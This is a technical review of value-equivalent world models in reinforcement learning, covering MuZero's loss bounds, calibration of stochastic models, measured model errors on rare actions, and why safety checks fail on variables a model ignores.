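The theorem does not require policies that choose actions at random, and leaving them out can enlarge the class of acceptable models. In a three-state example from the 2021 paper, a random policy can move back and forth between two states, which no deterministic policy can do. A model can be wrong about this movement and still give every deterministic policy its true value. Grimm and colleagues tested whether this extra freedom helps when a model has limited capacity. They trained models of Four Rooms on 100,000 policies, varied by either deterministic or random changes, and capped the rank of the transition tables at values from 104 down to 20. As the cap tightened, the models trained with deterministic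 changes led to better plans than those trained with random ones.

### What MuZero's loss bounds

MuZero trains on data from its *behaviour policy*, the policy that chose the actions in the recorded games. Grimm and colleagues show that a low MuZero loss also means a low proper value-equivalence error, but only for this one policy.

Their derivation simplifies MuZero in a few ways. It uses squared errors, leaves out the policy term, and assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's. The loss at a state $s_t$ is then

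$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[(G_{t+k}-v_t^k)^2+(r_{t+k}-\hat r_t^k)^2\Big]$$

The quantity to bound is $\lVert v^\pi-(\tilde{\mathcal T}^\pi)^K v^\pi\rVert$, where π is the behaviour policy and the norm is the root mean square over the states that π visits. It measures how much $K$ updates in the model change the policy's true value function. If the difference is zero in every state, the model is proper value equivalent for π.

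The first step removes the randomness of individual games. The average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so the average loss is at least as large as the squared errors in the *expected* values and rewards. Besides the reward errors, the derivation needs only two of the value terms. The $k=0$ term measures how far the network's value function $v$ is from its own n-step update, and the $k=K$ term measures how far the model's expected value after $K$ unrolled steps is from the environment's.

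The second step deals with the fact that $v$ is only an estimate of $v^\pi$. Replacing one with the other adds an error proportional to the distance between them, and the $k=0$ term limits that distance:

$$\lVert v^\pi-v\rVert\le\frac{\lVert(\mathcal T^\pi)^n v-v\rVert}{1-\gamma^n}$$

This is where the smoothness assumption comes in. The model may lead to states that π rarely visits, and an average over π's own states says little about the value error there. Grimm and colleagues therefore assume that the largest value error in any state is less than $g$ times the average one, for some constant $g$. Combining the two steps gives

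$$\lVert v^\pi-(\tilde{\mathcal T}^\pi)^K v^\pi\rVert^2\le ab\;\mathbb E[\ell],\qquad a=\frac{\gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma^n},\quad b=a+K+2$$

The constant $ab$ is large. With $K=5$, $n=10$, a discount of 0.997 and the most favourable $g$, $g=1$, $a$ is about 66 and $b$ about 73, so $ab$ is about 4,760. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the average loss would have to be below about 0.000002. In an environment with chance events, even a perfect model cannot reach a loss that low, because returns vary from game to game and the loss includes that variation. The derivation is therefore better evidence that lowering the loss tends to lower the error than that a trained model is accurate.

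The bound also concerns only one policy, while the theorem needs all the deterministic ones. The corridor model with the barrier has no error for a robot that goes left in A and right in B. If that were the behaviour policy, the loss could be zero and the robot would still never learn from its model that A leads to the dock. In practice MuZero explores and its policy changes during training, so its data cover more than one policy, which the bound doesn't take into account.

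### Training on past policies

To bring practice closer to the theorem, Grimm and colleagues added a buffer of past policies to MuZero. They regularly saved the parts of the network that compute the policy and the value, and kept 128 copies. An extra loss trained the current model to also predict the value functions of the saved policies. Since the rewards came from games that the current policy played, they used V-trace to correct for how likely each saved policy was to take the same actions.

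MuZero was tested with and without the buffer on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. Each run lasted 500 million frames, compared with 20 billion for the original system. The buffer raised the median score relative to human players. It gave a higher average score on 32 games and a lower one on 21, with four ties. Scores on *Seaquest* rose from about 27,500 to 141,700, while those on *Wizard of Wor* fell from about 79,400 to 54,100. A statistical test across all the games gave p = 0.044.

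That is weak evidence for the theory. The effect is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level, and an extra prediction task can help a network for reasons unrelated to value equivalence. The experiment measured scores but didn't check whether the model had become more accurate about a wider range of policies. Grimm and colleagues also point out that MuZero variants that replay old games may already get some of this benefit.

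Another approach is to keep the plan close to the policies that the data cover. *VPFlow* learns from recorded data and improves its policy by maximising the value its model predicts, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded behaviour. The penalty reduces the risk from the data's narrow coverage, but it also limits how far planning can improve on that behaviour.

### Approximate value equivalence

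The theorem requires exact values, which no trained network has. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), replaced the equalities with a tolerance ε. A model qualifies if

$$\lVert(\tilde{\mathcal T}^\pi)^k v-(\mathcal T^\pi)^k v\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V$$

This norm is the largest difference in any state, not an average. If $\mathcal V$ contains the value functions of the policies in Π, the model's value for each of these policies is wrong by at most

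$$\lVert\tilde v^\pi-v^\pi\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The bound follows from applying the model's $k$-step update repeatedly, starting from the true value function. The first application changes the value function by at most $\varepsilon$. Each later one changes it by at most $\gamma^k$ times as much as the one before, because discounting shrinks differences. The changes add up to at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma^k+\gamma^{2k}+\dots)$, which equals the bound.

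If Π contains all policies, the plan's value is at most twice this amount below that of the best possible plan. The factor is two because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue a worse policy by just as much, leading the planner to pick the worse one.

If the error over $k=5$ steps is ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.997, then $1-\gamma^5$ is about 0.0149. The values can therefore be wrong by up to 6.7, and the plan can lose up to 13.4, which is 134 times the original error. If the same error occurred over a single step, these limits would be 33.3 and 66.7.

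Whether a loss of 13.4 is large depends on the rewards. An agent that could earn a reward of 1 at every step would have a value of about 333, and a loss of 13.4 would be 4 percent of that. In a game whose only reward is 1 for winning, no plan can lose more than 1, so the bound gives no information.

MuZero also doesn't know the true value functions, only estimates of them. If each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, the loss is at most

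$$\frac{2(\varepsilon+2\gamma^k\varepsilon_{\text{approx}})}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ also at 0.1, the limit in the example rises from 13.4 to 39.8.

The most general result in the paper allows any set of functions:

$$\lVert v^*-v^{\tilde\pi}\rVert\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^k}\min_{c\ge1}\big(c\,\varepsilon+2\gamma^k\beta_c\big)$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable value function and $\tilde\pi$ is a policy that is optimal in the model. The number $\beta_c$ is the largest distance from any policy's value function to the nearest weighted sum of functions in $\mathcal V$, where the weights add up to 1 and their absolute values add up to at most $c$. Larger weights can allow closer approximations, but they also multiply the model's errors, so the bound uses the $c$ that best balances the two. The limit rises steeply with $\beta_c$. If the best choice in the example were $c=1$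 with $\beta_c=0.5$, the limit would rise from 13.4 to about 146.

Adding functions to $\mathcal V$ closes gaps in the guarantee, but a model with limited capacity then fits each function less well. Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off in Four Rooms, using between 1 and 19 random functions and transition tables of different ranks. With the lowest-rank tables, some models trained on only a few functions led to better plans than models trained on more.

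The bound from MuZero's loss does not directly supply the tolerance ε that these bounds require. That tolerance has to hold in every state and, for the planning guarantee, for every policy, while the loss gives an average over the states that one policy visits. A model can have a tiny average error and a large ε because of a few states that were very rare in its training data. Only measurement can show how far off its values are for other policies.

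### Models that sample their predictions

The original MuZero's model is deterministic. A *stochastic* model gives probabilities for several next states and draws one at random, which seems the natural choice for an environment with chance events. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss is *uncalibrated* for such models, meaning that a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still give wrong values, even if the true model is among the candidates.

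Let $X$ be the value of a next state drawn from the model, with mean $m$, and let $Y$ be the value of the next state that really occurred, with mean μ. The loss compares the two:

$$X-Y=(X-m)+(m-\mu)+(\mu-Y)$$

The draws are independent, so when we square this and take the average, the cross terms vanish. What remains is

$$\mathbb E[(X-Y)^2]=(m-\mu)^2+\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

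The first term is the error that training should reduce. The last term depends only on the environment, so the model can't change it. The middle term penalises uncertainty in the model's predictions, even when the environment is random. The first two terms sum to the average of $(X-\mu)^2$, so the loss is lowest when the model always predicts the next state whose value is closest to μ.

Suppose a state leads with equal probability to endings worth 0 and 10, so its true mean value is 5. The environment also has an ending worth 6 that never follows from this state.

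| Model | $(m-\mu)^2$ | $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ | $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ | Loss | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Always the ending worth 6 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 26 | 26 |

The loss is lower for the second model, which is certain of an impossible outcome and gets the value wrong as well.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the middle term, which they estimate from the variance of the predicted values across several samples from the model. Two samples are enough, and the model can generate as many as needed, even though a recorded game has only one real outcome for each moment. The last column of the table shows that the true probabilities have the lower loss after this correction.

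A second problem arises when the same loss also trains the value function, as it does in MuZero. The model might draw the ending worth 10 when the real game ended with 0. The loss then pulls the value of the ending worth 10 towards 0. Over many games, this pulls the values of both endings towards 5, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. MuZero's term for $k=0$, which compares each state's value with returns from that state, pulls them back, but only partway. Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this, because it only ensures that the values are right on average. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately.

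An earlier paper, *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), looked for this bias by adding random noise to the actions of a simulated humanoid learning to run. With little noise, a MuZero-style loss worked as well as it did with none. At the highest noise level, it did no better than a baseline that ignores values, while the performance of a related method that trains the value function separately fell less.

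The 2025 paper tested the correction on 1,000 random problems with 50 states each and on seven simulated tasks with a humanoid or a dog. On the random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. On the simulated tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results for the humanoid and made less difference for the dog. When the loss trained only the model, the correction changed little for either one.

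The same variance term appears outside value-equivalent models. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a world model for robots that trains on squared errors between sampled and real states. This loss is lowest when the model's predicted variance is zero, in any environment. Earlier work had interpreted the model's low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness. A world model can thus have high confidence just because its loss rewards it, so that confidence may be unreliable as a warning signal.

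### Why a deterministic model can be enough

MuZero's original model avoids the variance problem because it doesn't sample, so $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ is zero. It need not fail in a random environment, even though it can predict only one outcome, because a single latent state is enough if its value equals the average value of the possible outcomes.

Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists if the state space is compact and connected (roughly, bounded and in one piece) and if the value function, the encoder and the environment's probabilities vary continuously. The encoder must also map each real state to a different latent state. The average value of the possible next states lies between the lowest and highest values in the space. Because values change continuously across a connected space, some state has exactly that average value, and the model can predict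 that state.

The result depends on its conditions. In the example with endings worth 0, 6 and 10, no state is worth 5, so no deterministic model of those endings gives the correct value. The result also covers only one step, and it shows that a good model exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

In the proof, the model's predicted state encodes some real state with the right value, but that real state may be one that could never come next. This can happen even though the encoder is perfectly faithful, so a latent state that accurately represents the present doesn't ensure that the predicted ones represent possible futures.

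Most of MuZero's descendants use a consistency loss, which can conflict with accurate value prediction when the model is deterministic. If two next states are possible, the prediction that minimises a squared consistency loss is the average of their encodings. The value of that average equals the average of their values only if the value function is linear in the encoding, apart from a constant. Otherwise, the model has to trade accurate values against closeness to the encoded states. Even so, removing the consistency loss in the 2025 experiments hurt results on the dog tasks and left the agents unable to learn the humanoid ones.

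Deterministic models are not clearly the better choice in practice. Stochastic ones did better on the dog tasks, even though that simulator has no randomness, and deterministic ones did best on the humanoid tasks. Voelcker and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that randomness in the model makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors.

### When the state representation is learned too

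The theorem and the bounds by Grimm and colleagues, like the definition of value equivalence, take the states as given. MuZero has to learn its states, and its encoder can discard information before the dynamics function receives it. Under the policy "always go left", cells A and B are both worth 0 and neither gives a reward. An encoder trained only on this policy can map both cells to the same latent state. No dynamics function can then predict that moving right reaches the dock from B but not from A.

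For one class of problems, researchers have proved that a MuZero-style method can learn the representation as well. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* studies systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state $x_t$ and the control input $u_t$, plus random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t$$

The program receives only the noisy observation $y_t$ and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input. It does not receive the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The aim is to minimize the long-run average cost.

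The method starts with a single recording of $T$ steps under random inputs. It fits the cost over the next few steps as a quadratic function of the recent observations and inputs, and factors the result to get an encoder. It then learns the dynamics by predicting the same kind of cost one step later, and computes the best controller for the learned model. With high probability, the controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so doubling the data roughly halves this bound.

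This guarantee assumes that the system settles down without control and that every control input carries a cost. It also assumes that the inputs can influence every part of the state, that the observations eventually reveal every part, and that the costs eventually depend on every part.

The assumption about costs rules out state variables that never affect the cost. A cart whose cost depends only on its position can satisfy it, because velocity affects later positions and therefore later costs. A system that includes a lamp with no effect on anything violates it. When all the assumptions hold, the encoder recovers the best possible estimate of the real state, up to a fixed linear change of coordinates. Predicting costs can therefore produce a grounded latent state, but the proof assumes that every part of the state affects current or later costs.

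The analysis also identifies a problem called coordinate misalignment. The predicted cost depends on the length of the latent vector, which rotation doesn't change. A method that predicts only one step ahead can therefore learn the encoder in one set of coordinates and the dynamics in a rotated set. Both predict costs correctly, but their coordinates don't match. The method in the paper fixes this by finding the matrix that best maps predicted latent states onto encoded ones, the same comparison used in a consistency loss. According to the paper, MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, but the proof doesn't cover multi-step prediction because the equations are much harder to analyse.

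Learning from costs alone also takes more data than standard methods that learn from observations. Each step provides a single cost instead of a vector of observations, and the method has to fit a quadratic function instead of a linear one. As the recording gets longer, the error shrinks at the same rate as in the standard methods, but it grows faster with the size of the system.

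## How accurate trained MuZero models are

MuZero's training data cover far fewer policies than the theorem on optimal planning requires. He and colleagues measured how far trained models are from value equivalence as a result. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. However, their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. None of the three environments had chance events.

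For a state and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the environment pays with the rewards that the model predicts when it unrolls from the encoded state:

$$\text{error}=\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(r_k-\hat r^k\big)\right|$$

The error for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would choose, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Neither measure uses the value network, so both test only the encoder and the learned dynamics.

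### The agent's own policy

The behaviour policy is the easiest case for the model because it collected the model's training data. He et al. sampled states that the agent visits in play and looked up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, as far as the models were unrolled in training.

The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon in all three environments. This growth is expected, because learned models usually accumulate errors over long predictions, but it means that the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy best represented in their training data. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the errors fell towards the end of training, possibly because the policy had stabilized.

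A model can also have low errors for a good policy without predicting the effects of actions. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a good agent's ten-step return is always about 9.87 with the discount of 0.997 used here. A model that predicted a reward of 1 whatever the agent did would get this return exactly right, but it would be useless for predicting a fall.

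### Unlikely action sequences

He and colleagues next went through all 256 possible action sequences in each environment, with 8 actions per sequence in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two. For each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank over many states and agents.

The model's error was larger for action sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to produce. This held in all three environments and throughout training, and the pattern seemed to strengthen as training went on. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the behaviour policy becomes more deterministic, which leaves fewer alternatives in the data. Sequences of unlikely actions quickly become rarer as they get longer. An agent that picks a certain action 1 percent of the time will pick it five times in a row about once in ten billion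 attempts.

The ranking alone doesn't prove that missing data cause the errors. Unlikely sequences often topple the pole or crash the spacecraft, and these events might be harder to predict however much data the model had.

### Policies from other stages of training

A third experiment helps separate these explanations. He and colleagues used the model from one training step to evaluate the same agent's policy from another step, starting from states the agent visited at the model's step.

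Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. These policies keep the pole up and land the spacecraft, so the difficulty of predicting crashes is unlikely to fully explain the errors. Because of these errors, a search in an early model can miss a better policy, as with the barrier in the corridor.

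In Breakout, the choice of policy made little difference. He et al. think five steps are too few for the policies to earn visibly different rewards. When they repeated the test over 50 steps in all three environments, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was clearer. But 50 steps is five to ten times as far as these models were unrolled in training, so some of the extra error comes from using them beyond their training range.

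### Search with and without the policy prior

In the last experiment, Jinke He and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning. They ran tree search in the learned model and in the true one, each time with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. They called search with the uniform prior "free search". To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network and estimated the value of each new node by playing random actions in the model, up to a planning horizon of 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

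| | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than in the true model | Better than the prior without search, but the gain is much smaller than in the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Same as Cart Pole |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the prior without search |

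When the search uses the true model, the policy prior mainly saves time, and search without it catches up as the number of simulations grows. With the learned model, the gap didn't close quickly, so He and colleagues suspected that the prior was also protecting the search from model errors. To test this, they measured the model's errors along the paths the search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favours, and the model's predictions were more accurate.

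MuZero's selection rule shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one action has an average value of 0.6, and another has a prior of 0.01 and no visits yet, so its value counts as 0. After 50 simulations, the usual number in Atari, the untried action scores 0.01 × √50 × 1.25 ≈ 0.09, and the search ignores it. It would need about 2,000 simulations to catch up. With a uniform prior over four actions, the search would try it within the first ten. (During training, MuZero adds some random noise to the prior at the root, so the agent does occasionally try such actions.)

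He and colleagues conclude that the prior speeds up the search, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search where the learned model is accurate. The evidence for the second effect is good, although the direct check covers one environment at one early point in training.

The failure of free search shows that the learned dynamics cannot support planning by themselves, but MuZero does not rely on them alone. It uses its value network instead of playing random actions for 128 steps in a model trained over 10 steps. Random play also consists largely of unlikely action sequences, on which the model does worst.

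### How much planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested the full system, including its value network, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search to compute the targets for its policy, to choose actions while it collects training data, and to choose actions at test time. They switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, with ten training runs per variant and task. Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. In all variants below, the agent acts at test time by sampling from the policy prior, without search.

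| Task | Search only for targets | Search only for collecting data | Search for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a small version with random mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
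| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9 by 9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A minimal variant that never looked more than one step ahead had a median of 46.7. So most of the benefit of planning comes during training, and an agent trained with search usually doesn't need it afterwards. Go and Acrobot are the exceptions. On the small Go board, MuZero won 72 percent of its games against a strong amateur-level program when it used search and 40 percent when it didn't.

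In a separate test of finished agents on the seven tasks other than Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. More search didn't help further, and with 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal search. Hamrick and colleagues consider this a possible sign of accumulating model errors.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the true simulator, and the median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 points. This seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, where the true model was far better than the learned one, but Hamrick and colleagues kept the learned value network and the prior. A perfect model adds little if the prior already picks nearly the best action or if the value network misjudges the alternatives.

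There is strong evidence that the value network misjudges actions to which the prior gives a low probability. Performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally, regardless of the prior, and picks the one with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, yet even this did much worse than following the prior with no search. Performance also collapsed in the true simulator, where the value network was the only learned part the search used. Hamrick and colleagues infer that value errors tend to be larger for low-probability actions. Jinke He and colleagues found the same pattern in the learned dynamics, with the value network removed.

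Hamrick and colleagues found similar problems in new situations when they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply with more. Searching with the true simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still scored well below the level they would have reached by training directly on the new mazes.

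He et al. speculate that learning such a limited model still helps because predicting several steps ahead gives the network a better internal representation of values and policies. An experiment in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), which trained a version of MuZero on recorded data, fits this view. Training the model to predict five steps ahead greatly improved the agent even when it chose its actions using only one-step predictions.

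### Rare actions and safety checks

The model's predictions are weakest for actions that the agent hardly ever takes. People checking whether an agent is safe often want to know about these actions, such as what would happen if a warehouse robot braked hard with a full load or took a corridor that it normally avoids.

Reading the search tree would not help much, because the prior makes the search unlikely to try rare actions, and the tree may contain no node for them. The checker could force the model to unroll those actions or flatten the prior to widen the search. Both methods would rely on the dynamics and value networks where they have had the least data, and replacing the learned dynamics with a perfect simulator would not fix the value network.

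An agent's good performance is weak evidence that its model is accurate, because that performance depends partly on the policy prior steering the agent away from actions the model misjudges. For example, an agent can perform very well for years while its model is badly wrong about an emergency stop. Such errors are most dangerous if something later forces the agent into situations it doesn't usually encounter.

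He et al. measured the size of the model's errors but not their direction. The direction matters a lot for a safety check, because a model that is too pessimistic about rare actions causes false alarms, while one that is too optimistic hides real dangers. The measured errors are also in rewards, which the model was at least trained to predict.

### Evidence from later agents

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond the agents that He and colleagues trained. Their environments were small, fully observable and deterministic, and the latent states had only 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander. Deterministic environments may make MuZero look more accurate than it would in random ones, where Voelcker and colleagues showed that its loss can lead to wrong values. The results may also understate the accuracy of improved versions, because He and colleagues used plain MuZero. For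 Breakout they ran EfficientZero's code with its improvements switched off, and they caution that their conclusions don't transfer directly to agents with added losses. They expect losses based on reconstruction or consistency to generalise better when data are scarce.

The evidence on added losses is mixed. Hamrick and colleagues reran five of their tasks with a loss for reconstructing observations. Learning usually began sooner, and in Acrobot the variant that used search only to compute training targets now earned some reward, but final performance was otherwise much the same. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Similar losses clearly improved its scores on new levels when it had trained on at least 100 levels, but barely improved them when it had trained on 10. Neither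 study measured the accuracy of predictions for unlikely actions.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2, which trains with a consistency loss. The test was much like the one with policies from other stages of training. It used TD-MPC2's value networks to estimate the value of actions taken by a much stronger agent, BMPC, on a dog-running task. When TD-MPC2 had trained without planning, the estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode. Training with planning partly corrected this, probably because the planner had tried a wider range of actions.

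Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found the opposite error in TD-MPC2, which overestimated the value of its own policy prior. They compared the predicted values with the average return over 100 real episodes in which the agent followed the prior without planning. The predictions were too high by 15 percent for a simple hopping robot, 231 percent for a trotting dog, and 746 and 2,159 percent for two humanoid tasks with 61 control inputs.

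A policy prior protects against model error when it stays close to the data. MuZero's prior does this because it imitates the search that chooses its actions. TD-MPC2 instead trains its prior to pick actions with high predicted values, while the planner collects the data. The prior can drift towards actions whose predicted values are too high, and since the planner rarely takes those actions, no experience corrects the mistake. Lin and colleagues added a term that keeps the prior close to the recorded actions, which greatly improved performance on the hardest tasks.

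Staying close to the data matters even more when an agent learns only from recordings, because it cannot correct its mistakes by trying things out. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced MuZero's deep search with a one-step look-ahead and added a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. Without the penalty, the method did not work well enough, especially when there was little data.

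The most encouraging recent result for value-equivalent models comes from *VPFlow*, which also learns from recordings. Its average success rate on 17 sets of simulated tasks was 63.2 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for the best simple method without a model. Its predicted latent states were orders of magnitude further from the encoded ones than in models trained to make the two match, and forcing them closer lowered the success rate. This contradicts the idea that planning needs accurate latent states. It is still consistent with He and colleagues, because the planner only considers actions that a policy trained to imitate the recordings would propose, so the search never has to rely on the model far from its data.

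A planner can also have a high success rate even when it ranks plans poorly. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied two planners that score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. They carried out the plans that the search had considered and checked which ones succeeded. The models they tested are not value-equivalent, but the same method would work for models that are. In a maze task, one planner reached the goal in 91 percent of episodes. Yet among the final candidates of a single wide search, the plan with the best score succeeded 75.7 percent of the time and a randomly chosen one 76.9 percent. The wide search had already filled the list with good plans, and planning again after each new observation corrected many of the remaining mistakes. Guei and colleagues likewise found that MuZero's planning can make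 up for inaccurate dynamics.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well a language model agent judges alternative actions in text-based household tasks. The agent's value network was given the real results of two possible actions and ranked them. It ranked 57 percent of 195 pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 71 percent in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between predicted values. Gao and colleagues therefore have the agent try alternative actions during training, and they weight each comparison according to how often comparisons with a similar gap have matched real outcomes.

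## Checking constraints on variables the model ignores

A delivery robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a loading bay by either of two equally long corridors. The north corridor has a raised door sill that cracks the robot's coolant hose, which then leaks for the rest of the trip. The south corridor is smooth. Delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the trip. The leak doesn't slow the robot down, and a mechanic repairs the hose overnight. Ignoring discounting, both routes have a value of 10.

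The full state includes the robot's position and whether its hose is leaking. Like the lamp, the hose is a superfluous variable as long as no policy reacts to it. A value-equivalent model may therefore merge the leaking and intact states, although people walking through the building would care a great deal about the difference.

### Why a check on the model fails

Suppose a safety officer wants to approve the robot's plan before it sets off, using only its world model. Two models can both predict the robot's movements correctly and assign a reward of 10 on delivery, while one predicts that the north corridor cracks the hose and the other predicts that the south corridor does. Both give the same rewards and the same value for every policy in training, so MuZero's loss is the same for both. A model that leaves out the hose fits equally well.

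Suppose there are two buildings, one for each of the first two models. Training on rewards, values and policies can produce the same hose-free model in both. A check that uses only this model and the plan must then return the same result in both buildings. The check is *sound* if it never approves a plan that causes a leak, and *useful* if it approves some plan whenever a leak-free one exists. A sound check has to reject the north route, which causes a leak in the first building, and the south route, which causes one in the second. It therefore approves no plan, and it isn't useful because each building has a leak-free route.

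A trained network may still happen to track the hose, but a check that relies on this needs evidence from outside the training loss, such as a label for each leak, a coolant sensor, or an engineer who knows about the sill.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, proved a closely related result for systems that change continuously. Their construction has a visible variable $x_1$, a hidden variable $x_2$ and a control input $u$. With one choice of constants, it reads

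$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1+x_2,\qquad h=1-x_1-x_2$$

The dots denote rates of change, and the system is safe while $h\ge 0$. The encoder keeps only $x_1$. If $x_1$ and $u$ stay at 0 and $x_2$ starts at 0, then $h$ stays at 1. If $x_2$ instead starts at 0.01, it grows exponentially and the system becomes unsafe after about 4.6 time units. The latent state and the action stay at 0 in both cases, so no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can tell the cases apart. Comparing the latent model's predictions with later latent states reveals no error, because the latent model is exact.

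The same thing happens with a cart that balances a pole on a track that extends 2 metres either side of its centre. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change retains enough information to balance the pole. Mootz and colleagues started one cart at rest in the centre and another 1.5 metres to one side, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The two runs had identical latent histories, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

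The proof requires the hidden danger to grow without limit. If the danger levels off, a filter can use the worst-case value of $x_2$ and keep $x_1$ low enough to compensate. The delivery robot can't compensate this way because no position makes up for a leaking hose, so a filter that used the worst case would keep it in the storeroom.

### Putting the leak into the reward

The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward, say 2 for each leak. The north route is then worth 8 and the south route 10, so a value-equivalent model must distinguish them, and the robot goes south.

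However, we can't tell from the value of 8 that there was a leak. A parcel that arrives late might also earn 8, and so might a route with a 20 percent chance of losing the parcel. The model may merge all three. If the building's rule is "no more than one leak in a hundred trips", we can't use the value to check whether the robot follows it. A large enough bonus for speed would also send the robot north again.

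A very large penalty partly avoids this problem. With a penalty of 1,000 and a delivery reward of at most 10, a route worth 9 can have a leak probability of at most (10 − 9)/1,000, or 0.1 percent. But the value must be accurate, because an error of 10, only 1 percent of the penalty, shifts the bound by one percentage point, enough to use up the entire allowance. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that planners keep reward, safety cost and constraint separate.

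### Predicting the cost separately

A *constrained Markov decision process* does this by giving the environment a second signal, a cost $c_t$, with its own limit $d$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma_c^t\,c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount for costs. If the cost is 1 whenever the hose cracks, the north route has an expected cost of 1 and the south route 0. Mathematically, the cost is just another reward, so value equivalence extends to it. A model that gives the correct cost value for a policy must predict how often that policy cracks the hose.

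This works only for costs named before training, so a model trained to predict leaks can still ignore whether the robot scratches the doors. It also works only for policies that the training covers. If the robot has always gone south, its data contain no cracked hoses. Even for leaks, the model has to keep only what affects future cost. Once the robot is past the sill, its hose won't crack on the rest of that trip, whether or not it is already leaking, so the model may merge the leaking and intact states there. Checking whether the robot is leaking on arrival requires a different cost.

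Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, built an agent of this kind called SPOWL. They took TD-MPC2's value-equivalent model, which doesn't reconstruct observations, and added networks that predict immediate and long-run cost. SPOWL estimates the total reward and cost of three-step action sequences, including what follows the third step. It prefers sequences that are at least as good on both counts as the average proposal from its policy, which it trains separately to keep costs near zero. If the resulting plan looks worse than the policy's action on either count, SPOWL follows the policy.

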